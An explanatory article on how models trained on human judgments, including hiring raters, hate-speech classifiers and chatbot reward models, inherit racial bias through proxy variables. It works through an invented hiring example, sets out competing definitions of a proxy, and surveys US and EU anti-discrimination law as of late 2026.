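# Detecting and correcting racial bias that reaches models of human judgment through proxy variables

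## How a model trained on human judgments picks up racial bias

A judgment model is a statistical model that predicts human evaluators' decisions, scores or preferences. Its developers pair each past judgment with a record of what the evaluator saw, such as a job application, a social media post or a chatbot's answer, and train the model to predict the judgment from the record. Employers and universities can use such models to rank applicants, online platforms to find abusive posts, and AI companies to train chatbots. If the evaluators treated people differently by race, a model that predicts their judgments well will tend to reproduce the difference. This can happen even when the developers withhold race from the model, because other inputs, such as an address or a turn of phrase, carry information about race.

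### Three kinds of judgment model

Developers use human judgments because the quality they care about is often impossible to record. An employer wants to know who will succeed in a job, but success is hard to define, and the employer sees it only in the people it hired. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives future job performance and the toxicity of online comments as examples of such qualities.

Applicant ratings are the clearest example. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studies a master's programme in public policy whose admissions officers score every application from 4 to 20. A judgment model for this programme predicts the score from the résumé, transcripts, letters and essays.

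Toxicity labels work similarly, with annotators in place of admissions officers. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, in which crowd workers had labeled each tweet as hateful, offensive, abusive or none of these. A classifier trained on such a collection predicts the label from the tweet's text.

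The least familiar case is the reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers. A chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt, a person ranks them, and developers fit the reward model to the rankings. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

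Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. The probability that an answer is preferred depends only on the difference between the scores, and an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Fitting the model adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. If annotators tend to mark down answers in a certain dialect, the model gives such answers lower scores.

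### Label bias

All three models treat a human judgment as the right answer. Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded judgment and the quality it stands for. Statisticians often assume that recorded labels differ from the true ones only by random noise (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*). Random noise averages out over many applications, but a deduction applied to one race remains, and more data only lets the model estimate it more precisely.

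The problem affects arrest records as well as ratings. Police arrest Black drug users at several times the rate of white drug users, although public health officials estimate that the two populations use drugs at about the same rate (Lum and Johndrow, 2016, *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms*). A model of arrests is therefore a poor model of drug use, because it overstates Black people's drug use relative to white people's.

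The direction is harder to establish with human ratings, because there is usually no independent record of the true quality. Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in another (0.35). These correlations alone do not prove label bias, since the tweets themselves might really have differed. To test for it, they had separate groups of crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer to whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone was 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in the other two. Since the wording of the tweets was the same, part of the original label came from the annotators. The size of the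 effect is less certain, because three quarters of the workers were white and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

The evidence that the annotators' race explains the bias is weak. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that white and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found tweets in African American English. Conservative annotators and those with more traditionalist views rated these tweets as more offensive. Recruiting a racially mixed group of annotators may therefore leave much of the bias in place.

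### Proxies and the failure of blinding

Blinding, the obvious remedy, means training or running a model without race among its inputs. Earlier research had found that dropping the sensitive variable often failed to reduce bias and sometimes increased it, but Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, still regularly met the idea among policymakers, company decision-makers and students.

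Blinding fails because of proxies, which are inputs, or combinations of inputs, that carry information about race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system predicts loan defaults from postcodes. The bank's data don't include skin colour, but if postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans by postcode harms people of one origin. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call this problem "redundant encodings", meaning that group membership can be recovered from data about something else. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, where a single input is enough, from complex proxies, which combine several inputs that are each only weakly related to race.

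Removing proxies for race, as well as race itself, would often remove useful inputs. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) studied the algorithms that courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again or miss a hearing. All the common ones exclude race, but nearly all of the possible inputs correlate with it, so excluding every correlate would leave an algorithm with almost no inputs.

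Lum and Johndrow predicted re-arrest in Broward County, Florida, from age, sex and criminal record, leaving race out. The predicted probabilities for Black defendants were still well above those for white defendants. Such a gap may combine bias with real differences in the inputs. The two can rarely be separated cleanly in real data, but they can be in an invented example.

### A hiring example

Suppose that an employer's evaluators rate every applicant by the following rule:

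rating = 50 + 10 × certificate − 4 × Black

"Certificate" is 1 for applicants who hold a professional certificate and 0 for others; "Black" is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white applicants. The certificate is a legitimate factor, an input that the decision-maker has decided, with reasons, may affect the judgment. The 4-point deduction is the direct effect of race, which is how much a judgment changes when race or perceived race changes and every other relevant factor stays fixed.

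Half the applicants are Black. Sixty percent of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants hold the certificate. Twenty percent of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants live in neighbourhood 1, and the rest live in neighbourhood 0. Within each race, certificate and neighbourhood are independent. The evaluators ignore neighbourhood.

White applicants then average 50 + 10 × 0.6 = 56 points, and Black applicants average 50 + 10 × 0.4 − 4 = 50. Of this 6-point gap, 4 points are the direct effect of race. The other 2 are an indirect effect, the part of a racial gap that passes through other factors, here the certificate.

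Now a developer removes race from the data and fits a model on certificate and neighbourhood. For every 100 applicants, the developer's data look like this (the model never sees the columns that involve race):

| Certificate | Neighbourhood | White applicants | Black applicants | Share Black | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 14.3% | 59.4 |
| Yes | 1 | 6 | 16 | 72.7% | 57.1 |
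| No | 0 | 16 | 6 | 27.3% | 48.9 |
| No | 1 | 4 | 24 | 85.7% | 46.6 |

The blinded model cannot distinguish between applicants in the same row, so its most accurate prediction for each of them is the row's average. In the top row, 24 white applicants at 60 points and 4 Black applicants at 56 average 59.4. In the row below, the same calculation gives 57.1, because more of the certificate holders there are Black and have lost 4 points. Living in neighbourhood 1 thus costs a certificate holder 2.3 points. It costs an applicant without the certificate 2.3 points as well (48.9 against 46.6), while the certificate is worth 10.5 points in either neighbourhood. The whole table reduces to one line:

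blinded prediction = 48.9 + 10.5 × certificate − 2.3 × neighbourhood

The evaluators never looked at neighbourhood, and the model penalises it. They gave 10 points for the certificate, and the model gives 10.5.

The reason becomes clearer if one writes each prediction as the rating without bias, minus 4 times the probability that the applicant is Black:

blinded prediction = 50 + 10 × certificate − 4 × P(Black | certificate, neighbourhood)

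From the table, that probability is 0.273 − 0.130 × certificate + 0.584 × neighbourhood. Multiplying it by −4 gives −1.09, +0.52 and −2.34, which are the distortions in the constant and the two weights. In effect, the blinded model estimates this probability from each applicant's certificate and neighbourhood and applies the evaluators' deduction in proportion to it.

Statisticians know the phenomenon as omitted-variable bias. Žliobaitė and Custers (2016), in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*, derive it for a model with one legitimate input x and one omitted sensitive variable s. If the true weights are b₁ and β, the fitted weight on x is

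b₁ + β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

For a model that uses only the certificate, β is −4, the covariance of certificate and race is −0.05, and the variance of the certificate is 0.25, so the weight on the certificate is 10 + (−4)(−0.05)/0.25 = 10.8. Dropping the neighbourhood column therefore does not restore the evaluators' true weight of 10. The distortion disappears only if the evaluators have no direct bias or the input is uncorrelated with race.

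Blinding reduces the average gap between white and Black applicants from 6.0 points in the ratings to 10.5 × 0.2 + 2.3 × 0.6 = 3.5 points in the predictions. The indirect effect through the certificate accounts for 2 of those 3.5 points, so 1.5 of the original 4 points of direct bias remain. The remaining bias also affects different people. A white certificate holder in neighbourhood 1, whom the evaluators would rate at 60, gets a blinded prediction of 57.1, while a Black certificate holder in neighbourhood 0 goes up from 56 to 59.4.

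The certificate-only model has a gap of just 2.2 points. Adding the neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting the evaluators' ratings but, on average, worse at predicting what the ratings would be without bias. A developer who checks accuracy only against the recorded ratings would therefore choose the wrong model. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel show that, more generally, extra inputs can lower a model's accuracy on the quality the developer cares about when there is label bias.

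In a variant of the example, the evaluators also deduct 1 point for neighbourhood 1. The gap in their ratings grows to 6.6 points, the gap in the blinded predictions grows to 4.1, and the blinded model's neighbourhood penalty grows from 2.3 to 3.3. The evaluators may be worried about a long commute, or they may be using the address as a stand-in for race, and their ratings would be the same either way. A regression that included race would recover the 4-point and 1-point deductions separately, but it would not show why the evaluators deducted the 1 point.

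### How much of the bias gets through

Isley and colleagues prove more generally that when label bias depends only on group membership, the bias a model inherits equals the evaluators' bias multiplied by how strongly the inputs reveal the group. Certificate and neighbourhood reveal race only moderately well, but rich text reveals it better.

To show this, they took 1,112 real applications and added a known bias to the scores, raising men's and lowering women's by up to 2.5 points on average. They then turned the application materials into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, and left gender out. A separate model could still recover gender from the embeddings almost perfectly. Given a random man and a random woman, it ranked them correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the largest bias, the share of women in the top fifth of predicted scores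 dropped to practically zero. Editing out names, pronouns and other gendered details reduced the rate of correct rankings only from 99.6% to 81.3%. These results are about gender, and although the algebra carries over to race, a developer would have to measure separately how well an application reveals race.

In tweets, dialect is a strong racial cue (a detail that signals race to a reader or a model), though not every Black author writes in African American English and not everyone who does is Black. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the smaller collection. Among tweets that the annotators had not labelled offensive, it flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in white-aligned English, so it was harsher on these tweets than the people it had learned from. The pattern also held on tweets from elsewhere, where classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to call a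 tweet offensive if its author identified as African American. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found higher predicted abuse for this dialect with all five datasets they tried.

The largest body of evidence from a deployed system concerns pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants by how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. The games contain no names or addresses, and the company tried to remove bias from every model. Yet 10.6% of testable positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning that their selection rate was below four fifths of the most-selected group's, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. Pooling all positions hides this, because the overall rates (52.5% for Black applicants,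 58.3% for white ones) pass the four-fifths test. The researchers measured disparities in outcomes but did not trace their source, so the result shows that racial gaps can occur even when the inputs have no overt racial content, but not that biased labels caused them.

That caution applies generally, because missing inputs can also produce a similar pattern. Suppose the evaluators in the hiring example had no racial bias and rated everyone at 50 + 10 × certificate, but the developer had no record of certificates. A model fitted on neighbourhood alone would penalise neighbourhood 1 by 1.2 points, because fewer people there hold the certificate. Isley and colleagues suspect something like this in their own data, where the model slightly favoured women even before they added any bias to the scores.

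A reward model can also pick up bias from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and friendship. The study examined values and did not test for racial bias, but it shows that one cannot simply infer the annotators' attitudes from a reward model's scores. Elle's results are consistent with this. When income groups were ranked by how well each of seven reward models matched their opinions, the rankings were very similar across models (a correlation of 0.91), but the rankings of ethnic groups agreed only weakly (0.3).

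### Why the choice of label matters

A developer could train the model to predict how the selected people turned out, such as how well an employer's hires performed, instead of predicting the human judgment itself. Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that this choice can reverse the bias.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, outcomes exist only for the people the decision-maker selected, a problem known as selective labels. Second, the decision-maker holds one group to a different standard. Third, the decision-maker knows something relevant that the data do not contain, such as an impression from an interview.

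Some numbers help, again invented. Take only the certificate holders, and suppose that after an unrecorded interview an applicant's expected performance is 56, 60 or 64, each equally likely for both races. The employer hires white applicants from 58 upwards. Because of the 4-point deduction, a Black applicant needs 62. The employer therefore hires white applicants at 60 and 64, but Black applicants only at 64. If performance turns out as expected, three models that all include race would learn the following:

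| What the model predicts | Training data | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | People hired | 62 | 64 |
| Whether the employer hired the applicant | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Performance, set to zero for those not hired | All applicants | 41.3 | 21.3 |

The model of performance favours Black applicants, because the employer held them to a higher bar and hired only the strongest. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and they prove that in such a setting the predictions for Black applicants rise or stay level as the employer's bias grows. The other two models inherit the bias, because their labels include the employer's decision. A judgment model belongs with these two by definition. The pymetrics models arguably do too, because each learned to tell a group of the employer's current staff from random profiles in pymetrics' database, which is closer to predicting who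 gets hired than who performs well.

The reversal does not make the performance model accurate. Both groups of certificate holders truly average 60, so the model overrates both groups, and it overrates Black applicants more. The result also assumes that the outcome is free of bias. If "performance" means a supervisor's rating, and supervisors share the evaluators' prejudice, training on that rating reintroduces label bias.

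Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with records of New York police stops from 2008 to 2013. In this setting, bias means that officers search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion than others. Searches of Black pedestrians therefore turn up contraband less often, and a model trained on search results rates them as lower risk. The researchers deleted some of the real searches to simulate officers with more or less bias. As the simulated bias grew, a model predicting contraband among people searched placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk, while a model predicting the search itself placed more there. Because the bias was simulated, the results confirm that the mechanism works with realistic data but don't show how New York's officers behaved.

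If the remaining inputs identify race perfectly, a blinded model of outcomes behaves just like one that includes race, and the reversal still occurs. Rambachan and Roth show that if those inputs identify race only partly, the gap between the groups' average predictions can move in either direction. The direction depends on whether the people whom the bias adds to or removes from the data resemble their own group or the other one.

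## Deciding which effects of race count as bias

In the hiring example, the blinded model leaves a gap of 3.5 points between white and Black applicants. How much of that gap to remove depends on what the developer counts as bias, which is not a statistical question. A developer who objects only to the evaluators' 4-point deduction will accept a final gap of 2 points, because white applicants hold the certificate more often, while one who thinks the two groups should have the same average score will accept no gap. These targets require different corrections, so the developer has to choose one before correcting the model.

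### Four targets

Let J(c, n, r) be the rating that the evaluators give an applicant with certificate c, neighbourhood n and race r, and let S be the corrected score.

The narrowest target is that no direct effect of race remains. Everyone gets the rating that the evaluators would have given a white applicant with the same certificate and neighbourhood:

S = J(c, n, white)

White is only a reference point here, and using Black instead would lower every score by 4 points without changing the ranking. In the example, the formula gives 50 + 10 × certificate. In the variant, where the evaluators also deduct a point for neighbourhood 1, the formula keeps that deduction.

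The blinded model does not meet this target, even though changing an applicant's race does not change its output. The target covers the evaluators' deduction wherever it ends up in the model, and part of that deduction remains in the neighbourhood penalty.

A stricter target also rules out effects through impermissible proxies. The developer sorts the inputs into legitimate factors and impermissible proxies, and removes whatever the evaluators deducted for the proxies. If neighbourhood is impermissible, everyone gets the rating of a white applicant from neighbourhood 0:

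S = J(c, 0, white)

This changes nothing in the original example, because the evaluators ignored neighbourhood. In the variant it removes the 1-point deduction, so the choice between these two targets depends on whether the employer will defend marking someone down for a long commute. The certificate could also fail the test, for example if the courses leading to it had turned Black students away. Everyone would then score 50, and the employer would have no basis for ranking them.

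Equal treatment of equally qualified people compares applicants by their true qualification q, whatever the evaluators thought of them:

average S for Black applicants with qualification q = average S for white applicants with qualification q

This must hold at every level of q, which is hard to check because true qualification is usually not recorded. If qualification depends only on the certificate, the evaluators miss the target by 4 points and the blinded model misses it by 1.4, while the formula 50 + 10 × certificate meets it. In the variant, keeping the neighbourhood deduction means that Black certificate holders score 0.6 points lower than white ones on average. This gap is consistent with the target only if living in neighbourhood 1 makes someone a worse hire.

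The certificate may also be a poor measure of qualification. Suppose that 60% of each group can do the job. All of the capable white applicants hold the certificate, but only two thirds of the capable Black applicants do, and nobody else does. This gives the example's certificate rates of 60% and 40%. Under 50 + 10 × certificate, capable white applicants average 60 and capable Black applicants average 56.7, so a score free of the evaluators' bias can still treat equally capable people differently. To close the gap, the developer needs either better evidence of ability or to interpret a missing certificate differently by race, because a third of the Black applicants without one can do the job and none of the white applicants without one can.

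The last target is equal average scores:

average S for Black applicants = average S for white applicants

The developer must now also remove the 2 points that pass through the certificate. They could add 2 points to every Black applicant's score, or leave race out and add 3.3 points for living in neighbourhood 1, which brings both averages to 56.7. Either way, Black certificate holders end up 2 points ahead of white ones on average. If the certificate measures qualification, the developer cannot both equalise the averages and treat equally qualified applicants equally here.

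| Target | Score in the example | Gap | Score in the variant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct effect of race | 50 + 10 × certificate | 2 | 50 + 10 × certificate − neighbourhood | 2.6 |
| No effect through impermissible proxies (neighbourhood) | 50 + 10 × certificate | 2 | 50 + 10 × certificate | 2 |
| Equal treatment of the equally qualified (certificate = qualification) | 50 + 10 × certificate | 2 | 50 + 10 × certificate | 2 |
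| Equal average scores | 50 + 10 × certificate + 2 × Black | 0 | 50 + 10 × certificate + 2 × Black | 0 |

Every target except equal averages can leave a gap in place, and someone has to decide that the gap is acceptable. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, warns that a programmer who tolerates some remaining disparity risks building a belief in natural racial differences into the model. That concern is fair when nobody has explained the gap, but it applies less to the 2-point gap here, which comes from a known factor, the certificate. An employer can believe the certificate matters for the job without assuming anything about why fewer Black applicants have it.

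### When relying on a proxy is like using race

Whether neighbourhood is an impermissible proxy depends on how "proxy" is defined. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, groups the existing definitions into statistical, historical and intentional ones. These lead to different conclusions about the hiring example.

The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define a proxy statistically, as a trait that predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. One can test this by adding race to the model. In the original example, the neighbourhood penalty then falls from 2.3 points to zero, so neighbourhood is a proxy. In the variant, it falls from 3.3 points to 1, so strictly speaking neighbourhood is not a proxy. Hellman objects that the definition misses a bank whose model excludes borrowers by postcode. This looks very much like redlining, the old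 practice of refusing loans to Black neighbourhoods, but postcode also tracks income and wealth, so it would still predict repayment after the bank controlled for race.

Historical definitions cover that case. Under these definitions, a trait is a proxy if past discrimination explains its connection with race, so neighbourhood in a segregated city would count in both versions of the example. But suppose a life insurer that is barred from using genetic tests looks instead at who belongs to a Facebook support group for a genetic disease. Membership seems an obvious proxy, but it doesn't meet the historical definition because no history of injustice explains who joins.

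Under US constitutional law, whether an effect counts as discrimination depends on intention. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans was not sex discrimination, even though 97.7% of veterans at the time were men, because the legislature had not adopted it to exclude women. By this standard, the blinded model contains no proxy, since nobody told it to penalise neighbourhood 1. In the variant, whether the model contains a proxy depends on why the evaluators deducted the point.

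Hellman thinks all three definitions describe real uses of the word, and that facts about language can't settle which is correct. People want to know whether to treat the trait as if it were race, and that depends on what discrimination is and why race deserves protection. In her example, an employer consciously disregards race but unconsciously sees a Black candidate as less qualified. This is racial discrimination if discrimination means that race caused the worse treatment, but not if it means acting for a racial reason.

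The first view holds that discrimination requires a reason, and judgment models have no reasons of their own. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* describes a British medical school that trained a program on its past admissions files in the 1980s. The program went on to disadvantage women and applicants with an immigrant background. The first view has the awkward implication that the selectors may have discriminated but the program that copied them did not.

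Hellman herself takes the causal view. She holds that race deserves protection because differential treatment by race is especially likely to demean people. A proxy should therefore count as race if using it carries a similar message. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same thing as marking down women. Excluding borrowers by postcode plausibly carries such a message too, though less clearly, because the history of redlining gives the practice a racial meaning. A university's preference for applicants whose parents did not go to college is not a proxy for race in her sense, even if the university adopts it to admit more Black students. Her test suits inputs with a public meaning, but it is hard to apply to text embeddings, because a penalty on one coordinate has no obvious meaning to anyone.

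The best argument for treating reliance on a proxy as equivalent to using race comes from *Learning to Discriminate* (Davies and Douglas, 2020), which discusses tools that courts use in sentencing to predict reoffending. Davies and Douglas define a perfect proxy as a combination of inputs that captures the whole correlation between race and recorded reoffending. If a tool uses a perfect proxy, adding race would change nobody's risk classification. Any objection to explicit racial profiling based on its objective results, such as who receives a longer sentence, therefore applies equally to the tool that leaves race out.

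Davies and Douglas find that most objections to profiling that don't concern its results also fail to distinguish between the two tools. A tool without race still typically uses age or a parent's criminal record, so it too may unfairly judge people by things they cannot control. It may also be unfair to judge people by a crude group average, but this doesn't favour either tool because both can draw on equally detailed data. The tools' perceived effects could differ, since people may feel less humiliated by profiling they don't know about. But this secrecy hardly favours the tool without race where citizens are entitled to scrutinise how the state treats them.

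On one account, even an embedding can acquire a racial meaning. In the thought experiment used to support this claim, the people of one town hate everyone from the next town, without knowing that their own town is entirely white and the other entirely Black. Once this becomes common knowledge, along with the racism that drove the towns apart, "I want nothing to do with anyone from there" plausibly becomes a racial insult, even from a speaker who still doesn't know. Similarly, once people know that a tool contains a perfect proxy for an oppressed group, continuing to use it without trying to mitigate the proxy's effects may express the same disrespect as using race openly.

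The argument weakens as the proxy becomes less perfect. If the two towns were 55% white and 55% Black, Davies and Douglas would be much less sure that the hatred had a racial meaning. The blinded model in the hiring example relies on an imperfect proxy, since it reproduces 3.5 points of a 6-point gap. The application texts that revealed gender almost perfectly are much closer to the perfect case. But an imperfect proxy is not always the milder option. Suppose a racial group is poorer, which raises reoffending, but has stronger family ties, which lower it. A tool that records income but not family ties will overstate the group's risk, and adding race would reduce the error.

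The main argument against treating proxies for race as equivalent to race is that almost every input carries some information about race, so the rule needs a cut-off, and statistics do not supply one. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that no formal property makes a variable a racial proxy, and cites court rulings as evidence. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court held that Hawaii had used ancestry as a proxy for race in deciding who could vote in certain elections, although the two did not match exactly. In 2023 Justice Clarence Thomas called laws for "freedmen" after the Civil War race-neutral, because not all Black Americans had been enslaved. Another federal court found that a ban on dreadlocks was not racial discrimination, because a hairstyle can be changed, even if it is closely associated with Black people. Judges in these cases treated the answer as obvious and gave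 no consistent test. The article argues that programmers make the same kind of political choice, with less scrutiny, when they drop postcodes but keep other inputs that correlate with race.

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes a comparative test. If two models predict equally well, the law should prefer the one whose inputs are weaker proxies for the protected trait. His example is a bank whose model predicts default from a change of surname and the number of joint accounts. Both inputs lose all their predictive power once the bank adds marital status, which suggests they were only proxies for it. If military service predicted default equally well and was unrelated to marital status, the bank should use that instead.

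The test has a serious weakness for judgment models, because "equally well" depends on what is being predicted. If the model is predicting the evaluators' ratings, neighbourhood counts as useful because it helps the model reproduce their bias.

The dispute over proxies matters less for the neighbourhood penalty in the original example than for the extra point in the variant. The penalty comes entirely from the deduction for race, so anyone who takes the causal view of discrimination can object to it without a theory of proxies. The extra point is more difficult because the employer has to decide whether neighbourhood may count, and should write down why.

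### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of race. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that doesn't mention race harms one racial group more than others. As Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains, employers can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate, unless business necessity justifies the policy.

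Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Once a worker shows that a practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can still lose if it refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its needs with less impact.

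The evaluators' 4-point deduction is disparate treatment. The blinded model's neighbourhood penalty fits disparate impact better, because nobody chose it and the employer would struggle to show that it relates to the job. The corrected score of 50 + 10 × certificate could also have a disparate impact. An employer that uses it to hire every certificate holder and nobody else would hire 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is two thirds, which is below the four-fifths threshold, so the employer may have to prove that the certificate matters for the job.

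Title VII also forbids employers from raising Black applicants' scores to improve that ratio. Section 703(l), another 1991 provision, bars employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race. A model's score very probably counts as an employment test score, and if it does, adding 2 points for Black applicants would be unlawful.

Reacting to a measured gap can also be legally risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

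### Using race to measure, to train and to score

A correction can "use race" in ways that affect applicants very differently.

Using race to measure means comparing groups, for example by checking how far the blinded model's average scores differ. No applicant's score changes.

Using race to train means including it when fitting the model. In the hiring example, a regression on certificate, neighbourhood and race recovers the evaluators' weights of 10, 0 and −4. The developer can then replace each applicant's race with the average across all applicants. Half the applicants are Black, so everyone loses 2 points and the score becomes 48 + 10 × certificate, which ranks applicants in the same order as 50 + 10 × certificate. The developer needs race data to find the weights, but not to score applicants with the finished model.

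Using race to score means that a person's own race changes that person's result, as with the 2-point bonus.

The legal risk is greatest when a model uses race in scoring. In the works that Fagan collects, scholars disagree about using race in training. Pauline Kim argues that some ways of removing bias from a model are not discrimination and need no special justification. Jason Bent thinks that corrections that take account of race need the same justification as affirmative action. Sandra Mayson notes that including race in a model may amount to intentional discrimination. The case for allowing race in training is strongest when two applicants who differ only in race always get the same score, as they do when race is averaged out.

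Davies and Douglas also argue that if an uncorrected model relies on a near-perfect proxy for race, using it may already be morally wrong in much the same way, and to much the same degree, as direct discrimination. The common objection that removing bias requires taking race into account, and so is itself direct discrimination, therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the uncorrected model. This argument is ethical and would not bind a court applying section 703(l).

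*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* raises a different objection to averaging out race. The method assumes race can be separated from its proxies, but officials have long used those proxies to decide what race someone was. Nineteenth-century courts looked at hair and noses. Late in that century, census takers were told to classify people of mixed Native American and white descent partly by the community they lived in. If where people live is part of what made them Black or white in others' eyes, it makes little sense to subtract the effect of "race" from the effect of neighbourhood.

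The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic in the original example, where the evaluators respond only to recorded race, but it does apply to the variant. If the evaluators deduct a point because they see living in neighbourhood 1 as a sign of being Black, the regression will attribute that deduction to neighbourhood, and averaging out race will leave it in the score. A developer who wants to remove it has to decide separately that neighbourhood is impermissible.

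### US law as of December 2026

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-based university admissions because the programmes lacked measurable objectives and an end point, and used race negatively and as a stereotype. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life. The ruling concerns the equal protection clause and Title VI, which covers bodies that receive federal money, rather than Title VII. It makes adding points by race very hard to defend in an admissions model at a university covered by either.

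The ruling is less clear on proxies. The Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", but Fagan points out that universities may still use neutral factors that correlate with race, such as income or parents' education. It remains unclear whether they may choose those factors to change the racial mix. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum by Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, which treats neutral criteria that function as proxies as unlawful if an institution designs or applies them to advantage or disadvantage people by race. The 3.3-point bonus for neighbourhood 1, which a developer would choose solely to equalise the averages, fits that description closely. Removing a penalty that exists only because evaluators marked down Black applicants is easier to defend, because the aim is to undo disparate treatment.

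The executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (April 2025) then changed how the federal government enforces the law, committing it to eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directs agencies to give such cases low priority, including those under the relevant section of Title VII, and requires a review of pending cases and court settlements. It also asks the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact. President Trump's stated reason is that the doctrine pushes businesses into racial balancing. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference argues that the order fundamentally misunderstands the law.

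The order cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII's disparate-impact section remains in force, and rejected applicants can still sue under it even if the government will not. Regulations are easier to change, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has also withdrawn much of its older advice. Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance* reports that it rescinded documents on voluntary affirmative action plans because it concluded they were inconsistent with Title VII. This makes it riskier for an employer to justify a race-conscious correction as affirmative action. In October 2026, the commission voted to withdraw its advice on screening applicants by criminal history, which critics often cite as a proxy for race (Colvin,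 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Measurement has also lost some official support. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex, data it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The change does not in itself stop employers from recording applicants' race and auditing their own models, but an employer with no other reason to collect the data now has less incentive to start.

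### European law on measuring bias

In the European Union, even collecting data on race is difficult. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to process data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act (2024) creates an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, who may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most tools for selecting job applicants and students.

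The provider may use data on race only if it cannot detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The article does not permit scoring people by race, and EU law separately prohibits direct racial discrimination in employment and education.

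In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act to extend the permission to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems and models outside the high-risk category. The proposal would also postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which the original Act scheduled for August 2026. Developers therefore need to check the current consolidated text before they collect data on anyone's race.

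## Finding the inputs that carry information about race

A developer who has decided which effects of race count as bias still has to find the inputs through which those effects enter the model. This is easy in the hiring example, which has two inputs and a known rule. A real model may have hundreds of inputs, and nobody can write down the rule that the evaluators followed.

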